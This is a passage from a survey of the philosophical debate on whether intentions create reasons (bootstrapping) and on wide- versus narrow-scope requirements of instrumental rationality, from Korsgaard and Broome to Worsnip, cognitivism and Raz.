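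Brunero replies with Gilbert Harman's example of a sniper who shoots his target knowing that the shot will alert the enemy. The sniper can explain why he alerted them by saying that killing the target was worth the risk. So he seems to have alerted them for a reason, although he never intended to. McHugh and Way deny that people act for a reason in such cases. They say that a runner who knowingly wears down the soles of his shoes does not wear them down for a reason.

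They also compare practical reasoning with reasoning about what is true. When you think about whether it will rain, you end up with a belief. The evidence supports that belief, and it makes no sense to speak of a reason for the proposition itself. Similarly, when you think about whether to go to the pub, you end up with an intention, so they conclude that practical reasons fundamentally support intentions. Brunero finds the comparison unhelpful because there are reasons for actions but none for propositions. If we took it seriously, he argues, we should conclude that there are no reasons for action.

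On McHugh and Way's view, reasons to act are just reasons to intend, so if the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, it is also a reason to drink it. They avoid this result by assuming that the money is only a reason to want or bring about the intention. They also allow that someone who rejects this assumption could restrict their theory to reasons of the right kind. Either way, they must exclude the benefits of merely having an intention before they can identify reasons to act with reasons to intend.

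Heuer denies that reasons to act are, as such, reasons to intend. You have an excellent reason not to go into space without a spacesuit, but nothing is wrong with you if you have never formed an intention about it. McHugh and Way answer that if you did consider the question, you could properly intend not to go because it would kill you. On their view, you lack a reason to spend time deliberating about it.

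Heuer holds that you have a reason to form an intention when having it would do some good. Usually it does good by making you more likely to act as you should, but it can also help in other ways. In one of her examples, Paul is nervous about taking a new date to the cinema tomorrow, and he would feel calmer now if his friend Ellie intended to go too. Ellie has no interest in the film and doesn't think her being there would help. She has a reason to intend to go, but because she knows she will have no reason to go, she cannot form the intention just to calm Paul.

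The case is different if Ellie would quite like to see the film. She doesn't have time for many of the films she would like to see, but the fact that her intention would calm Paul can lead her to make time for this one. So a benefit of intending can influence what a person decides to do, but only when she already has some reason to do it. Even then, Paul benefits mostly before the film begins. If he is calm by tomorrow evening and Ellie is suddenly very busy, his nerves today won't be much of a reason to go, and she will have to decide whether the film is worth her time.

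None of these three views turns the reward for intending into a reason to drink, but they leave open whether an intention, once you have it, could itself be a reason to act. McHugh and Way's theory makes that especially hard to accept. If reasons to act are reasons to intend, then an intention to go to France that was itself a reason to go would also be a reason for having that same intention. McHugh and Way discuss Pink's suggestion that an intention can generate reasons by leading you to stake things on what you intend to do. They reply that if you will lose a deposit by staying at home, that is a reason both to go and to intend to go. But the reason is the money you would lose, and while you are still deliberating whether to go, you have no settled intention that could have led you to risk it.

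## Broome's requirements in place of reasons, 1997–2001

Bratman defended the demand to take the means to one's ends by appealing to the usefulness of plans. In 1997 Christine Korsgaard defended it by appealing to what it is to choose an end. John Broome then argued that the demand is real but does not rest on a reason created by the choice. Much of the later debate uses his terms.

### Korsgaard on willing an end

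Most philosophers agree that practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and argue only about whether it also requires morality or prudence. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997, reprinted 2008), Korsgaard asks why it requires even this much, and rejects two traditional answers.

Empiricists, following David Hume, explain our actions by our desires. Korsgaard objects that they cannot explain how the instrumental principle, which requires us to take the means to our ends, guides anyone, because on their view we cannot violate it. Suppose you say that you intend to learn the piano, but you never practise. If your end is just whatever you want most, your failure to practise suggests that you wanted other things more. In that case learning the piano was never your end, so you did not violate the principle by not practising.

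Rationalists think it is simply true that we ought to take the means to our ends. We can break such a rule, but Korsgaard thinks rationalists cannot explain how it motivates us, because someone could accept it as true and still wonder why it should move them to act.

Her own answer is that the principle gets its authority from the agent's autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. As Wallace (2001) describes the view, when you choose to do something you accept a "law", a general principle about which features of your circumstances give you reason to do it. If you choose to learn the piano, you might accept that the pleasure of making music gives you reason to learn. That commits you to practising, and if you don't practise, you fall short of a standard you set yourself.

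This is why philosophers such as Brunero read Korsgaard as holding that intending an end gives you a reason for the means. If your choice has the authority to settle what counts as a reason for you, choosing the piano gives you a reason to practise. But Wallace's description also fits a weaker claim, that choosing commits you to *treating* something as a reason, whether or not it is one. A man who decides to poison his rich uncle may accept a principle on which the inheritance is a reason to do it, and that principle may be false.

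Korsgaard can say more to the poisoner, because she thinks his choice also commits him to the moral law. She argues that reason could not require us to take the means to our ends unless it also required us to have certain ends. So she doesn't think a decision creates reasons no matter what its end is. Wallace calls the approach "extremely ambitious", and it does seem to require proving a lot to explain why someone who intends to see a play should buy a ticket.

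### Two arguments that intentions are not reasons

Broome's explanation assumes much less. He argues that intentions are not reasons, then looks for another way to explain what is wrong with intending an end but neglecting the means to it.

In *Are Intentions Reasons?*, Broome (2001) named the bootstrapping objection in honour of Bratman. His first argument is about a phone call that you have no reason to make or not to make. If deciding to make the call gave you a reason to make it, you would then have to make it. Broome asks how you could create a reason for yourself out of nothing.

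Verbeek suspects that this is not the strongest example available, and notes that most authors use evil intentions instead. He has a point, because when nothing counts for or against an act, it does little harm to conclude that you ought to do it, and a defender of the naïve explanation could readily accept that conclusion.

The second argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose you are wondering whether to visit Paris. The reasons are slightly against going, but you weigh them wrongly and decide to go. You soon discover the mistake, before you have invested anything in the decision. Should you change your mind?

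Suppose your reasons for going to Paris have a weight of 9 and your reasons against have a weight of 10. If your intention added 2 in favour, as in the theatre case, it would follow that you ought to go because of an error you have already found. In the passage Piller quotes, Broome replies that you should change your mind, because the intention does not count "one whit" in favour of going. Whether you should go depends only on whether your original reasons favoured it.

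It matters that you have invested nothing. Suppose that 3 of the 10 points against going came from the price of the train ticket, and that you have already bought a ticket you cannot return. Staying at home will no longer save you that money, so the case against going falls to 7, and you should go after all. But the purchase changed the balance, by altering what you stand to lose or save. The intention led you to buy the ticket but was not itself a reason, as with the hotel deposits in Pink's example.

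Piller notes that the case has the same structure as one in Bratman's 1981 paper, about whether to meet Susan or Kathy. Unlike the akratic theatregoer, the traveller decided in line with his judgement but got the weighing wrong, so akrasia can't be the source of the problem. One can still reply, as Piller does, that only faultless intentions are reasons.

Bratman's account of reconsideration doesn't support going to Paris either, since you have already reconsidered and found the answer. Broome and Bratman agree about this case, though they explain the authority of intentions differently.

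### The narrow and wide forms

Broome had set out his positive view two years earlier, in *Normative Requirements* (1999). He argues that being rational consists in following *normative requirements* as well as in acting for reasons, which people often treat as the whole of rationality. He also argues that these requirements, rather than reasons, govern correct reasoning about what to believe and what to do. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by confusing requirements with reasons.

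The requirement that matters most here concerns means and ends. Let E be an end and M a means to it. One can state the requirement in two ways:

- **Narrow form:** If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- **Wide form:** Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

The sentences differ mainly in how much "rationality requires" covers. In the narrow form, it covers only the intention to do M, and the rest of the sentence states when the requirement applies to you. Broome accepts the wide form, in which it covers the whole conditional.

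You may or may not intend E, you may or may not believe that M is necessary, and you may or may not intend M. That makes eight combinations. In the table, E is poisoning your uncle and M is buying the poison.

| | Intend to poison him | Believe you must buy poison to do it | Intend to buy poison | Wide form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | **Violated** |
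| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Satisfied |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Satisfied |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Satisfied |
| 8 | No | No | No | Satisfied |

Only row 2 violates the requirement. In row 4 you intend to poison your uncle but don't believe you need to buy poison, perhaps because you already have some in the shed. In row 5 you intend to buy poison but not to poison your uncle, perhaps because you want to kill rats. Row 1 satisfies the requirement even though you intend to murder your uncle, because the requirement is only about coherence.

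Row 2 is also the only combination that violates the narrow form, so both forms count the same people as irrational at any given moment. But the narrow form requires the person in row 2 to intend to buy poison, while the wide form requires him only not to be in row 2. He can meet the wide requirement if he forms the intention to buy poison (row 1), stops believing that he needs to buy it (row 4), or gives up the murder (row 6). Critics of the wide form doubt that these three changes are all equally rational.

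The requirement as stated is slightly too simple, because you sometimes expect a necessary means to come about without your intending it. In a later paper, Broome imagines that the Queen intends to catch a plane at 10.00 and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at 6.00. She also intends to get up at 5.00 to feed the corgis, so she expects to be awake at 6.00 anyway and can be perfectly rational without intending to be. Broome therefore limits the requirement to means that you believe will come about only if you intend them. He also specifies that all the attitudes belong to the same person at the same time.

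### Why the poisoner has no reason to buy poison

Suppose that you do intend to poison your uncle and do believe that you have to buy poison. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Rationality requires that, if you intend to poison him and believe that you must buy poison to do it, you intend to buy poison.
2. You intend to poison him and believe that you must buy poison to do it.
3. So rationality requires you to intend to buy poison.

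The conclusion would follow from the narrow form but not from the wide form, and a comparison with necessity helps to show why. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor. It doesn't follow that Tom is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year. The necessity belongs to the connection between being a bachelor and being unmarried, not to Tom's being unmarried. Broome calls the corresponding step with reasons *factual detachment*, and he thinks that anyone who relies on it needs to give an argument for it.

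*Normative Requirements* originally put the point in terms of what you ought to do. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates it with an argument about a wealthy aunt. If you want to poison her, you ought to use cyanide; you do want to poison her; so you ought to give her cyanide. The conclusion is plainly false. On Broome's view, wanting to kill her "normatively requires" you to give her cyanide, but this implies only that you ought to make it true that if you want to kill her, you give her cyanide. You can do that by ceasing to want her dead.

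In his reply to Joseph Raz, Broome rejects another argument for the same conclusion. You satisfy the wide requirement if you either give up the end or intend the means. According to this argument, if you have a reason to do one or the other, you have some reason to do each. Broome gives a counterexample. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could eat the lunch in front of you, or you could kill yourself. Either would prevent the hunger, but you only have a reason to eat lunch, and not even a slight reason to kill yourself.

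The poisoner is in the same position. He may have a reason either to give up his plan or to intend to buy poison, and he can act on that reason by giving up the plan. It doesn't give him any reason to go to the shop.

Broome does accept detachment in one kind of case, where the condition is a fact you cannot change. In a 2009 manuscript that Piller quotes, he applies this to promises. Morality requires that, if you have promised to do something, you do it. Once you have promised, you cannot change that fact, so morality requires you to do what you promised. The man who intends to poison his uncle can still drop his intention, so this kind of detachment does not apply to him.

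The same manuscript extends the argument to beliefs. Suppose the evidence is almost strong enough to require you to believe that carbon dioxide emissions are harmful. You also believe, on no evidence, that carbon dioxide is poisonous, and you believe that if it is poisonous, emissions of it are harmful. If these beliefs were reasons, they could add enough to the evidence to require you to believe that emissions are harmful. But you cannot add to the evidence just by believing something. Worse, your belief that carbon dioxide is poisonous would be a reason for itself, since everyone can accept that if carbon dioxide is poisonous, then it is poisonous.

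Broome's requirements avoid both results. Rationality requires you not to hold the two beliefs without also believing what follows from them, and you can comply by dropping the belief you had no evidence for.

### Strict but relative

The relation between intending an end and intending the means is, in Broome's terms, strict but relative.

The requirement is *strict* because, unlike a pro tanto reason, it cannot be outweighed. If you intend an end, believe that a means is necessary and don't intend the means, you are irrational to that extent, however unpleasant the means is.

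A further objection to treating intentions as reasons is that reasons can be outweighed, so in one respect they are too weak to do what defenders of the naïve explanation want. Suppose the poisoner's intention gave him a reason with a weight of 2 to buy poison, and the risk of being caught in the shop gave him a reason with a weight of 3 not to. He would then have more reason not to buy it. If we judged him only by the balance of reasons, we could not fault him for still intending to poison his uncle, believing that he had to buy the poison, and not intending to buy it. But that is the combination we wanted to criticise. The risk may be an excellent reason to give up the murder, but it doesn't make it coherent to go on intending the murder without intending to buy the poison.

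The requirement is *relative* because you are required to intend the means only in relation to your intending the end. By contrast, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it whether or not you have decided to.

Cullity's example of the concertgoer shows how this explains the force of an intention. She decides to go to the concert against her own judgement, and is then too lazy to book. She is in row 2, since she intends to hear the concert and believes that she needs a ticket, but doesn't intend to book one. That is enough to make her irrational, so we don't have to find a reason for her to book. She could also have resolved the irrationality by deciding to stay at home and prepare for her meeting, which she judged better.

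Broome also applies the idea to carrying out an intention. If you intend to ring a colleague this afternoon, you have to ring unless you *repudiate* the intention, which means deliberately giving it up. But according to Broome, you can repudiate an intention without having any reason to.

This works well for the traveller who finds his mistake about Paris, because he only has to change his mind. It works less well for the person who keeps deciding to ring and then changing her mind for no reason until the office closes. Since she deliberately gives up each intention, she violates none of these requirements. If her fickleness is irrational in itself, something else has to explain why. She may have wasted her afternoon, but that would only show that she had reasons to make up her mind.

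### Does rationality give us reasons?

In an interview, Richard Marshall asked Broome how intentions can engage our rationality if they are not automatically reasons. Broome compared them to contracts. A contract engages the law because the law requires you to fulfil your contracts, and to pay compensation if you don't. Similarly, an intention engages rationality because rationality requires you to intend the necessary means to what you intend, and not to have contradictory intentions.

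The comparison explains how an intention can make a difference without being a reason, but it takes the requirements of rationality for granted. Korsgaard asked where the principle's authority comes from, and Bratman at least offered an account of what planners gain by following it. Broome tells Marshall that the requirements are simply facts about rationality.

Broome's view about whether these requirements give us reasons has shifted. In his earlier work he used "ought" for them, which implied that you have a reason to comply. In 2005 he withdrew this, admitting that he had no grounds for it and was "simply being careless", and said he was agnostic. In the interview he says he thinks that you necessarily have at least some reason to be rational, though he cannot prove it. Stronger reasons can defeat that reason, as in Derek Parfit's examples in which being rational on a particular occasion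 would have very bad results.

How much the uncle case proves depends on whether rational requirements always come with reasons. If they do, the narrow form gives the poisoner a reason to intend to buy poison, and only the wide form avoids bootstrapping. If they don't, the narrow form avoids it too. It still implies that rationality requires him to intend to buy poison, but he may have no more reason to comply than he would have to follow a silly convention. That result is less alarming, but it still seems odd that rationality should require this of a would-be murderer when he could give up the murder instead.

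## The dispute over wide and narrow scope, 2004 onward

Broome's wide requirement allows a man who intends to poison his uncle to become coherent by giving up the plan, but it counts two other changes of mind as equally good ways to comply. In "The Scope of Instrumental Reason" (2004), Mark Schroeder argued that this is a mistake. Niko Kolodny raised a related objection the next year in "Why Be Rational?" and also asked whether anyone has a reason to be coherent.

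### Three ways out of an incoherent plan

Suppose that in March you decide to play a piano sonata at your own birthday party in June. You believe you won't be able to play it unless you practise every evening, and you know you won't practise unless you form the intention to. But you don't intend to practise. You can get out of this incoherent state in three ways:

- You can form the intention to practise.
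- You can give up the plan to play.
- You can stop believing that you need to practise.

You satisfy the wide form whichever you do. But suppose you take the last way out because you don't feel like practising. You haven't heard yourself play the sonata well, and no teacher has told you it is ready. You persuade yourself that talent will be enough. Your attitudes now fit together, but only because you have deceived yourself.

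Giving up the plan is harder to assess. If you think about three months of scales and decide that the party isn't worth it, you have changed your mind for a good reason. You might instead give up the plan just because you aren't going to practise. Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, calls this irresolute and thinks it is typically unreasonable. That seems right if you could easily practise and are just lazy. But if you know from experience that you won't practise, whatever you decide, it may be sensible to cancel the performance and book a pianist.

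Schroeder supports the objection with a case about beliefs concerning what one ought to do. Someone who believes she ought to visit her sick mother, but doesn't intend to, can form the intention or give up the belief. If she gives up the belief because she isn't going to visit anyway, she is rationalising. Schroeder objects that, under the wide-scope requirement, this is as good a way to comply as following her conscience.

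The narrow form seems to do better, because it requires her to intend the visit and you to intend to practise. But it has trouble when the starting attitudes are irrational. If you believe through wishful thinking that you ought to bet your savings on a horse, the narrow form implies that rationality requires you to intend to bet, which is implausible. And if you recognise the mistake and drop the belief, you haven't failed to do anything rationality required.

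### Good and bad grounds for changing your mind

Way replies that you can satisfy a wide requirement and still be irrational, because rationality also depends on *basing*, the grounds on which you form, keep or drop your attitudes. For example, if you believe something only because you want it to be true, your belief is irrational even if the evidence supports it.

Rationalisation is faulty because of what it is based on. You drop the belief that you need to practise because you believe you aren't going to, and that is the wrong sort of basis for dropping it. Way sketches two theories that would explain why, but doesn't commit himself to either.

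On one theory, a good ground preserves correctness in the way that a valid argument preserves truth. If you ought to visit your mother, it is correct to intend to visit her, so a true belief that you ought to visit her leads to a correct intention. But "I won't practise" and "I need to practise" can both be true, so someone who gives up the second belief because of the first can be dropping a true belief on the basis of another true belief.

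The other theory appeals to normative reasons, and holds that a belief is a good ground for dropping an attitude only if what you believe would, if true, be a reason against that attitude. The fact that you won't practise is no evidence that you can play the sonata without practising, so it is a bad ground for giving up the belief that you need to practise.

John Brunero also defends the wide form against the charge of symmetry in "Instrumental Rationality, Symmetry and Scope" (2012). He accepts that the three ways out are not equally rational but denies that this counts against the wide form. Other requirements can explain the difference, such as the requirement not to change your beliefs about the world without evidence. Some versions of the wide form also leave out the third option by taking your belief about the means as given and requiring you either to intend the means or to give up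 the end.

Schroeder saw a difficulty with appealing to other requirements. Suppose there were a rule against dropping your belief that you ought to visit your mother. Then you could comply with both that rule and the wide requirement only by intending to visit her, which seems to bring back the narrow form. Way avoids this because his principles forbid dropping the belief on certain grounds rather than altogether. If you learn that your mother has a contagious illness and wants no visitors, you can drop the belief on good grounds and don't have to intend the visit.

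Way thinks the wide requirement is still needed, because principles about basing don't explain what is wrong with someone who forms all her attitudes on good grounds but never forms the intention. For example, someone who believes on excellent evidence that she ought to visit, but doesn't intend to, is irrational even though none of her attitudes has a bad basis. The version of the principle that Rippon defends in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* doesn't fault you for neglecting a means you don't know about, or for neglecting one sufficient means when you are taking another that is just as good. He expects a complete account of instrumental rationality to include further principles.

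These replies answer Schroeder's objection as he stated it, but they leave the wide form unable to explain by itself why practising is usually the sensible response to your incoherent plan.

### Whether you can reason your way out

Kolodny agrees that coherent attitudes are not enough for rationality. If you had two inconsistent beliefs and a bolt of lightning removed one of them, you would be in a better state, but you wouldn't have reached it rationally. He thinks this is a problem for the wide-scope form, because a genuine requirement to avoid a conflict must let you reason your way out of it in either direction.

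Suppose someone with toothache believes she ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to. She can reason from her belief to an intention to go, but she can't reason from not intending to go to dropping the belief, because reasoning has to start from an attitude and she lacks the intention. She could start from the belief that she doesn't intend to go, but that wouldn't satisfy Kolodny's test. He concludes that there is no wide-scope requirement here.

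Way rejects the test. The woman may *know* that she ought to see a dentist, and then there may be no rational way for her to give up the belief. She is still irrational if she doesn't intend to go, because the fault lies in having the belief without the intention. Under Kolodny's test, this combination would break a wide requirement only if she could rationally give up something she knows, which seems too demanding.

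If she can't rationally drop the belief, her only remaining option seems to be to form the intention. Way admits that this may look like the narrow form again, but he thinks it is harmless. It would only show that narrow requirements hold when the starting attitudes are rational and can't rationally be dropped. The poisoner and the akratic theatregoer would not be under such requirements, since they can and should give up their intentions.

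The disagreement also depends on what the requirements are supposed to govern. A *state requirement* prohibits being in a certain condition at a given time. A *process requirement* concerns how to change your attitudes from then on. Kolodny (2007) argues that the choice between wide and narrow state requirements matters only as much as the difference between not violating a requirement and satisfying one. Fink reports in *The Property of Rationality* that Broome likewise holds that whether a person is fully rational doesn't depend on the scope we give to such requirements.

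The choice matters more for process requirements. Kolodny suggests that a wide process requirement would have to require the woman either to form the intention because of her belief or to drop the belief because she lacks the intention. If she can't reason in the second way, there is no such requirement. Way replies that the requirement could be just to form the intention or drop the belief, with separate principles about basing determining which grounds are good. He adds that Kolodny's version is too strict even about forming the intention. If she decides to go because she wants the pain to stop, without thinking about what she ought to do, she seems perfectly rational.

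### How a narrow requirement could avoid bootstrapping

Defenders of the narrow form need their own way to keep the poisoner's intention from giving him a reason to buy poison.

Schroeder answers in "Means-End Coherence, Stringency, and Subjective Reasons" (2009) that the requirement concerns reasons as they appear to the agent. In Cullity's case of the doctor and the lethal drug, you ought to take the drug given what you believe, though you have no actual reason to. Similarly, if the poisoner believes that he ought to kill his uncle and that he needs poison to do it, from his point of view he ought to buy poison. We can accept the narrow requirement in this sense without thinking that anything really counts in favour of buying poison.

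This works best when people believe they ought to pursue their ends, but people often lack that belief. Cullity's concertgoer thinks she ought to stay at home and prepare for a meeting, so as things appear to her, she has no decisive reason to buy a ticket. You might also choose the piano over Hume while thinking you had equally good reasons for both. To cover such cases, Schroeder needs the intention to come with some appearance that the end is more worth pursuing than the alternatives. That appearance is hard to find in someone who thinks her decision is a mistake.

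In "Violating Requirements, Exiting from Requirements, and the Scope of Rationality" (2011), Errol Lord defends the narrow form by distinguishing between complying with a conditional requirement, violating it, and *exiting* from it. For example, the law requires you to insure your car if you own one. You comply by insuring it, and you violate the law by owning the car without insurance. If you sell the car, you exit from the requirement, because it no longer applies to you. Lord was answering Brunero's argument that the narrow form condemns people who sensibly give up the attitude that made the requirement apply. On Lord's view, the poisoner who gives up the murder has exited from the requirement to intend to buy poison and has not violated it.

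If Lord is right, both sides can agree that the poisoner may give up the murder, but they still disagree about what rationality requires of him while he intends it.

Kolodny, developing remarks by Broome, also argues that narrow requirements can conflict. Suppose you intend to play at your party in London on Saturday and to run a race in Paris that day. You believe that playing at the party requires being in London all day and that running the race requires being in Paris. Under the narrow form, you are required both to intend to stay in London and to intend not to, which you can't rationally do. The wide form requires neither intention, because you can give up the party or the race. Lord can say that you should exit from one requirement, but until you do, rationality seems to make incompatible demands on you.

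Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, identifies a further ambiguity in requirements of this kind. It may be true that you ought to be kind to the people next to you whenever you are on a plane, but not *because* you are on a plane. Similarly, people who intend an end might usually have to intend the means, without their intention explaining why. Sylvan thinks a genuine principle of instrumental rationality has to make the stronger claim that the requirement holds because you have the end, which is also the claim that makes people worry about bootstrapping.

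### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Kolodny avoids bootstrapping in a more radical way. He argues that at least some process requirements are narrow in scope, and he accepts that reasons to conform to them would lead to implausible bootstrapping. But he doesn't think there are such reasons, so the poisoner gains no reason to act by forming the intention.

This is surprising, because when someone calls us irrational we usually feel that we ought to do something about it. Kolodny explains this feeling by our beliefs about what we have reason to do. Suppose the doctor has convinced you that the drug will cure you, but you don't intend to take it. A friend who knows that the drug is lethal could truthfully call you irrational, though she wouldn't advise you to take it. But because you believe the drug will save your life, her criticism would seem to you to point to a strong reason for taking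 it. Kolodny calls this the *transparency account*. When we think about what rationality requires of us, we look through the requirement to the reasons we think we have, so the requirement seems to have a force of its own, which it actually lacks.

An objection that people generally do better if they are coherent would face the same difficulty as Bratman's pragmatic defence of planning. It would give no reason to be coherent on an occasion, like the poisoner's, when incoherence does more good. Kolodny also doubts that coherence is worth having for its own sake, as friendship and knowledge are.

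The transparency account works better for some kinds of incoherence than others. For the person who believes she ought to take the drug, that belief makes taking it seem worthwhile. But the concertgoer believes that she has most reason to stay at home, so if she looks through the requirement to her supposed reasons, she finds a case against going. This explains why she might feel pressure to cancel her plan, but not why she should feel any pressure to buy a ticket if she keeps it. In "The Myth of Practical Consistency" (2008), Kolodny questions whether there are separate requirements of this kind on intentions, and Joseph Raz had already called instrumental rationality a myth.

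Broome was agnostic in 2005 about whether we have reason to be rational, though he later said that he believed we do. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* describes scepticism about such reasons as increasingly popular, and notes that philosophers often present it as a consequence of treating reasons as *primitive*, meaning that we cannot explain what a reason is in terms of anything more basic. The paper argues instead that someone who takes reasons to be primitive, and who denies that normative facts derive from facts about rationality, ought to recognise reasons to be rational. At least part of this seems right, because treating reasons as primitive doesn't settle what we have reasons to do. The sceptic therefore needs a further argument that we have no reason to be rational.

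### Kiesewetter: incoherence as a sign of a bad attitude

In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Benjamin Kiesewetter agrees with Kolodny that there are no independently binding requirements of coherence. But he thinks we always have reason to be rational, because being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons available to us. Incoherence seems irrational because anyone who is incoherent must have failed to respond correctly to some of those reasons.

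For example, if your evidence makes it 70% likely that a shop is open, it makes it only 30% likely that the shop is closed, so you can't have enough evidence to believe both. If you do believe both, we can tell that at least one belief is unsupported, even if we know nothing about the shop. Being incoherent isn't a further mistake beyond holding the unsupported belief.

Larger sets of beliefs are harder for this approach to explain. Suppose a historian makes 500 independent claims in a book, each 99% likely on her evidence. The chance that they are all true is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%. She seems to have excellent evidence for each claim and also for the claim that at least one of them is wrong, though these beliefs can't all be true. If she is irrational, it isn't because she lacks sufficient evidence for one of her beliefs. A defender of Kiesewetter can reply that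 she isn't irrational, which many people would find plausible.

Intentions raise a harder problem, because we often have sufficient reason for each of several options. Suppose you have equally good reasons to study Hume and to take up the piano. You choose to study Hume, but then don't intend to read any of his works. Your reasons for studying Hume are as good as they were when you made the choice, and you had no decisive reason to read him, since you could have taken up the piano instead. So it isn't obvious which reason you have failed to respond to.

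One answer is that you now have a reason to drop the intention. Since you aren't going to read Hume, intending to study him achieves nothing, and it may waste time by leading you to plan around it. This explanation still allows your attitudes to affect your reasons. But it only gives you a reason to drop an intention, which is much less troubling than if deciding to poison someone gave you a reason to do it.

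The answer is weaker when an idle intention does some good. Perhaps intending to study Hume makes you feel cultured, does you no harm and leads to no planning. You would still seem incoherent if you kept that intention while believing that you had to read Hume to carry it out and not intending to read him. Kiesewetter could say that feeling cultured is the wrong kind of reason for an intention. But then wasted planning may look like the wrong kind of reason against it, since that too is an effect of having the intention.

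### Worsnip: coherence as a separate part of rationality

Alex Worsnip thinks such cases show that rationality has two parts. In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), he distinguishes *substantive* rationality, which is responding to reasons, from *structural* rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. He denies that either reduces to the other.

Worsnip explains which attitudes fail to fit together by appealing to what it is to have them. If someone said, "I intend to play in June. I can't play unless I intend to practise. And I don't intend to practise," and then carried on untroubled, we would suspect that she didn't really intend to play, or hadn't understood what she was saying. On his account, attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who has them together is disposed to give one up once she clearly sees that she has them all.

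The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related suggestion, that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is partly what makes something an intention. This may explain why nobody could be incoherent about all her plans all the time. But by itself it doesn't give someone who usually takes the means to her ends a reason not to fail to do so just once.

Worsnip's own answer is that incoherence gives us reasons about how to deliberate. When you are deciding what to do about the party, you have reason to ignore the option of intending to play, believing that you must practise and not intending to practise. You can then choose among the remaining options by weighing the usual reasons. This resembles Bratman's view that a plan filters options, except that the filter applies to combinations of attitudes. Worsnip's view also doesn't lead to bootstrapping. Ignoring the incoherent combination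 gives the poisoner no reason to buy poison, and his reasons not to murder anyone still determine which of the coherent combinations he should choose.

A critic can still ask why we have a reason to deliberate in this way, and Kolodny's doubts about coherence may apply here too. Bratman later looked for an answer in the value of governing oneself.

Sylvan accepts that practical rationality has a structural part that doesn't reduce to apparent reasons, but denies that the relation between means and ends belongs to it. If I intend to respect your privacy and so decide to knock before entering your room, knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to here, and I don't treat it as a means of producing more respect for privacy. Sylvan would explain the rationality of such intentions by what we value and how we value it. Sylvan also agrees with Daniel Fogal that rationality involves *pressures*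 as well as requirements. Pressures can be stronger or weaker, which would allow us to say that someone who neglects a trivial plan is less irrational than someone who neglects her life's project.

### Explaining coherence by consistent beliefs

Some philosophers have tried to explain means-end coherence by requirements on belief that almost everyone already accepts. This approach is called *cognitivism* about practical reason, and Kieran Setiya defends a version of it in "Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason" (2007). It starts from the idea that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Applied to Cullity's concertgoer, the explanation runs roughly as follows:

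1. She intends to be at the concert, so she believes that she will be there.
2. She believes that she will be there only if she books a ticket, and that she will book one only if she intends to.
3. It follows from these beliefs that she intends to book.
4. But she doesn't intend to book. If she is aware of this, she can't consistently keep her other beliefs.

Her fault is therefore like that of someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed. This fault doesn't depend on whether she has a reason to go to the concert, so the explanation works just as well for an akratic or wicked plan. This makes cognitivism attractive to anyone worried about bootstrapping. R. Jay Wallace had given a similar explanation in 2001 using a weaker assumption, that you must at least believe it is *possible* for you to do what you intend.

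Bratman objects that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose the concertgoer believes that she will be at the concert, that this depends on her intending to book, and, mistakenly, that she does intend to book. Her beliefs are consistent, yet she intends an end without intending the means she believes necessary. Inconsistent beliefs therefore can't be the whole explanation of her irrationality.

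Cognitivists can reply that a rational person knows what she intends, so the mistaken belief is a failure of theoretical rationality. But not every such mistake seems irrational. Even if every one were, we would be criticising the concertgoer for misunderstanding herself, when the obvious problem is that she hasn't settled on doing what her plan requires.

Cognitivism also seems to favour the wrong solution. When our beliefs are inconsistent, we should normally keep the ones that the evidence supports. If the concertgoer has always been too lazy to book tickets, the evidence suggests that she won't book this one, so she should conclude that she won't be at the concert. The requirement to have consistent beliefs doesn't favour buying a ticket instead. And if the forgetful man can intend to post his bills without believing that he will, the explanation doesn't apply to him at all.

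Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, tries to reduce all of practical reason to requirements on belief. Earlier cognitivists reduced only parts of it. David Velleman, for example, did not reduce desires or the reasons they provide. On Ratoff's view, desires and intentions are both kinds of belief, and someone deciding what to do is predicting from the evidence what she will do. You can predict that you will retire one day because retirement brings leisure and you tend to do things that bring leisure. Ratoff thinks ordinary decisions work the same way. You first predict which outcome you will try to bring about for its own sake, then reason about means by working out what is most likely to cause it.

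Ratoff assumes that the more modest versions of cognitivism are defensible, and so doesn't try to settle the older disputes about whether we believe we will do what we intend. But the radical version may help with Bratman's objection. If an intention to book is itself a certain kind of belief that you will book, there are fewer possible cases in which someone believes that she will book, as a means to hearing the concert, without intending to. Whether any such cases remain depends on how well Ratoff can distinguish an intention from a mere expectation using only beliefs.

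The radical version also has trouble with bootstrapping, because it treats reasons for action as a kind of evidence about what you will do. Ratoff has to exclude some of this evidence, since your long record of offending hosts at parties is no reason to offend the next one. On Ratoff's account, evidence can be a reason only if it is about what you will do as an end or as a means to one, and only if it leads you to act in the right way. But deciding to poison your uncle is good evidence that you will try to kill him, and that you will buy poison as a means. Unless something else excludes this evidence, your decision could give you a reason to carry it out.

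## Raz and the transfer of reasons from ends to means, 2005 onward

It seems more natural to trace our reasons for taking the means to an end to whatever makes the end worth pursuing than to the decision to pursue it. A decision to poison your uncle may be good evidence that you will buy poison, but it seems an odd reason to buy it. If playing a sonata would be worthwhile, however, that is a reason both to play it and to practise. Philosophers call this the *transmission* of reasons. If transmission explained all our reasons for taking means, intentions would not have to supply any, and there would be no bootstrapping.

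In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Raz combined this idea with a separate account of what is wrong with people who neglect the means to their ends. Later that year the same journal published comments by Broome, Schroeder, David Sobel and R. Jay Wallace, with Raz's reply.

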